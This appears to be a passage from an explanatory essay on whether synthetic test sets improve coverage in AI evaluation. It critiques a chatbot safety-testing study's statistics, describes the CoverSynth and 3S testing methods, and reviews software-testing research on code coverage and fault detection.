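The difference in failure rates between human-written and three-level questions varies a lot between chatbots. One chatbot failed on 31.8% of the human-written medical questions and 32.3% of the three-level ones, which is almost the same. Another failed on 1.9% of the human-written self-harm questions and 9.9% of the three-level ones, the fivefold increase highlighted in the paper's summary.

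The paper gives p-values for the effect of the third level of 0.0027 for medical advice and 0.0076 for self-harm. These treat every answer as independent, although all four chatbots answered the same questions. The percentages imply only 288 three-level medical questions and 348 two-level ones. If the chatbots always failed on the same questions, the p-values would be about 0.08 for medical advice and 0.11 for self-harm. The correct p-values lie between these and the published ones, so the effect of the third level is less certain than it looks.

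People checked 700 of the judge model's judgments and found 60 errors. That error rate, 8.6%, is larger than either increase from the third level (4.9 and 2.7 percentage points). Errors that affect both sets of questions equally would mostly cancel out, but the paper doesn't give separate error rates for the two sets. If the judge wrongly flagged about three more safe answers per hundred on the three-level questions, that alone would produce the whole increase on self-harm.

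Three independent safety classifiers flagged between 0.6% and 4.2% of the answers to the three-level self-harm questions, while the judge flagged 16.5%. Rashid and colleagues conclude that the classifiers miss subtle problems. That may be right, but the judge's definition of failure was also broader and could include an answer that gave no details of where to find help.

### Harder questions or wider coverage

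Even if the third level does raise failure rates, it may do so by making the questions harder rather than by improving coverage. The paper doesn't report a coverage score for any of its datasets. Rashid and colleagues note that their questions and the human-written ones were more implicit than the generic ones, which may have contributed to the failures. The instructions for the generic medical questions asked for a clear symptom and an explicit demand for a diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot trained to add a warning to medical answers would easily recognise such questions.

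Some of the extra failures may not be real failures. Malpractice liability was one of the two topics that produced most of the failures on medical advice. A question about who is liable for a surgeon's mistake is mainly legal, so a good answer might not need a warning about medical advice.

A test set can have a higher failure rate without having better coverage. The clinic's assistant made 312 errors on 10,000 test messages, a failure rate of 3.1%. Suppose the developers add 500 more stroke messages, and the assistant misses 80% of them as before. The failure rate rises to 6.8%, but the set still covers 18 of the 20 classes. If they instead add 500 overdose messages and the assistant handles them all correctly, coverage rises to 19 classes and the failure rate falls to 3.0%. A developer who judged test sets by their failure rates would choose the first addition, even though only the second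 improves coverage.

For a fairer comparison, researchers would start with two sets of questions of equal size, one from a shallow taxonomy and one from a deep one, and sort both using a separate list of scenario classes. People would need to check the sorting, since judge models often put items in the wrong class. The researchers would first compare failure rates within the classes that both sets contain. Any difference there must come from the difficulty or wording of the questions, because both sets cover those classes. They would then count the classes in which only the deeper set revealed a failure, and confirm each failure with new questions.

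Difficulty could still affect that count. Researchers could control for this by having a separate group of models or people answer all the questions, then matching the two sets on how often that group answers correctly. If the deeper set still revealed failures in more classes, the difference would be due to coverage. Simula's experiments varied taxonomy depth and difficulty separately, but they measured average benchmark scores after training, not the number of failures found.

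### Searching company documents

A newer study, *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), does measure coverage. It describes a generator from the company Scale AI that writes questions for testing systems that search an organisation's documents. The generator groups related passages, infers who is likely to use the documents, and plans questions across topics, users and kinds of reasoning. A program then checks that every quotation offered as evidence appears word for word in its source.

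One of its coverage measures sorts questions into 32 cells, according to which of eight purposes a question has, whether it needs several documents, and whether it needs several steps. If p is the share of questions in a cell, then:

spread = −(sum of p × log p over all cells) / log 32

The result is 1 when every cell has the same number of questions and 0 when one cell has them all. The measure can hide a missing cell just as accuracy hides a missing class. A set with no questions in one cell and equal numbers in the other 31 would score 0.99.

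Sharma and colleagues also report the share of topic clusters with no questions, and the share of documents that belong to a cluster with at least five questions. They compared generated and human-written questions most closely on technical support notes from TechQA and fictional company policies from RepLiQA. They tested nine systems: three standard search methods, and two kinds of AI agent, each run on three Claude models.

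| Measure | TechQA, generated | TechQA, human | RepLiQA, generated | RepLiQA, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in the coverage comparison | 128 | 374 | 147 | 685 |
| Spread over the 32 cells | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Topic clusters with no questions | 18% | 31% | 2% | 57% |
| Documents in clusters with at least five questions | 87% | 54% | 98% | 67% |
| Questions on which all nine systems cited every required document | 23% | 50% | 12% | 91% |
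| Best system's score for finding the right passages (maximum 1) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

The generated sets cover more with far fewer questions, so their size can't explain their better coverage. Systems also generally do worse on them. But 72 of the 100 answerable questions in the generated RepLiQA set, and 50 of the 100 in the TechQA set, need more than one document, whereas the human-written questions need only one. A system that has to cite three documents has three chances to miss one. Sharma and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the gap and say that they haven't isolated the causes. On TechQA, the best system was slightly better at finding the right passages for the generated questions than for the human-written ones.

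The generated sets showed differences between models more clearly than the human-written ones, which makes them more useful for choosing a model. In 12 comparisons between a smaller and a larger Claude model, the larger one was clearly ahead in all 12 on the generated questions and in 4 on the human-written ones. However, a test of difficult questions from a single class could also show these differences.

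The best evidence that coverage itself matters comes from questions with no proper answer. In the human-written sets, these are questions about information that the documents lack. CoverSynth adds questions with a false premise, a missing necessary detail, or an ambiguous reference. On RepLiQA, the six agents recognised 85% to 100% of the false premises, but only 6% to 42% of the questions with a missing detail. The human-written set had none of these, so it couldn't have revealed the weakness, however hard its other questions were. The exact rates are uncertain because the generated set had only 12 questions with a missing detail, and there were only 5 for TechQA.

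The same results also show that generated questions can make agents look better than human-written ones do. When the documents lacked the information, the agents recognised this for 72% to 97% of the generated RepLiQA questions but only 26% to 47% of the human-written ones, even though both sets cover that class.

Sharma and colleagues didn't test whether the questions resemble real users' questions, how much the results would change if the generator wrote a new set, or whether training on the questions would improve a system. They also didn't vary coverage while keeping the generator and difficulty the same.

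### Estimating performance in small groups

Synthetic data can also help when the real test data includes a rare group but has too few records from it to measure the system's accuracy well. Van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, proposed a method called 3S testing. They train a generator on all the real test data, use it to produce many records for the small group, and measure the system's accuracy on those records.

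Synthetic data can improve an accuracy estimate for a small group, even though the generator adds no new observations, by replacing a large chance error with a smaller systematic one. Suppose a system's true accuracy in a group is 80%. An estimate from 10 real records is typically wrong by about 13 percentage points because of chance. A generator that has learned general patterns from the other groups might produce an estimate that is always 5 points too high, which would usually be closer. With 400 real records, the typical chance error is only 2 points, so the real data would usually give the better estimate.

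Van Breugel and colleagues tested this on five medical and financial datasets, using a much larger set of real records to establish the true accuracy. The synthetic estimates were closer to the true accuracy than those from the ordinary test set, particularly for small groups. For groups defined by two features, such as race and age, the average error fell from 20.3 to 11.9 percentage points. An error of 12 points is still too large for a developer who needs to know whether accuracy is 85% or 95%.

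The method also helped predict performance in a different population. The researchers took models built on American cancer records and predicted their accuracy on British patients, using limited information about those patients, such as their ages. The predictions were off by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 25.8 when the researchers used the American test results as the prediction.

These successes depended on tabular data, researchers who knew which groups to examine, and a generator that had real examples to learn from. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* states that its central assumption is that the generator fits the data, and contrasts this with CheckList, which requires testers to know the scenarios in advance. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that the method may fail with only a handful of real examples and may also have limitations when there are many.

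One way to estimate the uncertainty of a result is to train several generators and measure how much their results differ. With five or ten generators, the resulting intervals were narrower than those from the standard alternatives and contained the true accuracy more often. But the generators are all trained on the same test data, so they could all produce similar wrong estimates if those data misrepresent the group.

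Like partial pooling, 3S testing is least reliable for a group that behaves differently from the rest. The results also may not carry over to language models. Rashid and colleagues cite a 2024 paper, *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, as evidence that synthetic tests become less representative as tasks require more complex reasoning.

### The debate in software testing

Software engineers have studied the link between coverage and failures for much longer. Code coverage is the share of a program, such as its statements, that runs during testing. To measure how well a set of tests finds faults, researchers often make small changes to the program, such as altering a constant. Each changed version is called a mutant, and the tests catch it if at least one test fails on it.

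Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, found that coverage predicted fault detection less well when they compared sets of tests of equal size. They drew 31,000 random sets from the tests that developers had written for five large Java programs, and measured the share of mutants (copies of a program with a small deliberate fault) that each set caught. Across sets of different sizes, the correlation between coverage and this share was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly. It was this high partly because larger sets run more code and also catch more faults. Among sets of equal size, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to about zero for one program, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for another.

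They also counted only the mutants in code that the tests had run. Among test suites of the same size, coverage generally had a low correlation with the share of these mutants caught. This makes sense because a test can run a line of code without properly checking what it does. Similarly, a synthetic dataset can include a scenario class but contain only easy cases of it.

The first apparent contradiction came from *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), presented at the same conference. It compared many open-source projects and found that, of the coverage types it examined, statement coverage best predicted how many mutants the tests caught. It also pointed out that developers usually evaluate a single set of tests for a program rather than compare several.

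Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes, gave a fuller reply in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They argue that holding test set size constant is unrealistic, because developers don't set out to write exactly 100 tests and then choose them at random. Developers write tests to exercise parts of the program, and the number of tests follows from that. If better coverage requires more tests, comparing only sets of equal size removes part of the effect of coverage.

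They also identified a statistical problem in studies of whether tests catch one particular fault. The result is either yes or no, which limits how strongly it can correlate with a score. If 90% of the test sets catch the fault, the correlation with a normally distributed score can't exceed 0.58, however strong the relationship is. This objection applies more to a later study of real faults than to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who used many mutants and measured the share that each test set caught.

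Chen and colleagues then ran a more realistic comparison on 231 real faults. They added tests one at a time, keeping only those that increased coverage, and compared the result with an equal number of random tests. On average, the tests chosen for coverage were more likely to catch the fault. But when they removed tests from a set that had caught a fault, without reducing its coverage, the smaller set often missed the fault. Coverage was therefore useful for choosing the next test, but two sets with the same coverage could differ greatly in what they caught.

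The evidence from tests written by language models is similarly mixed. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) collected more than 100,000 such tests from 11 models for *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* Models with higher average branch coverage tended to produce tests that caught more mutants, with a correlation of 0.82, but among test sets from the same model, the correlations were mostly below 0.2. The number of tests made little difference, unlike in the 2014 study.

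Coverage became unreliable when the models received code that already contained the bug. A model that writes tests from faulty code can mistake the fault for intended behaviour, so a test may run the faulty line and still pass. The clinic's sepsis messages have the same problem when their expected answer is wrongly given as "appointment this week".

Coverage also becomes less informative near its maximum. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), tests written by language models ran almost 100% of the code, and line coverage correlated at only 0.11 with the share of mutants caught. But *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) cites a study by Chekam and colleagues in which fault detection rose markedly only once coverage was high. Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledge that they could have missed such an effect because their test sets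 rarely reached very high coverage.

### Low scores and high scores

Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage may show that tests are inadequate, but high coverage doesn't show that they are effective. The studies of synthetic data support the same conclusion. A low score points to classes where a failure would go unseen, just as the agents' trouble with missing details went unseen on RepLiQA. Even when the score is high, the items may be too easy, their expected answers may be wrong, or the list of classes may be incomplete.

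Software testing gives some reason to expect that items written to fill coverage gaps will find more faults than the same number of random items. None of these studies has shown this for synthetic datasets with difficulty held constant. Until one does, developers have good reason to use coverage to decide what to write next, but not to treat a particular score as proof that they can stop adding items.
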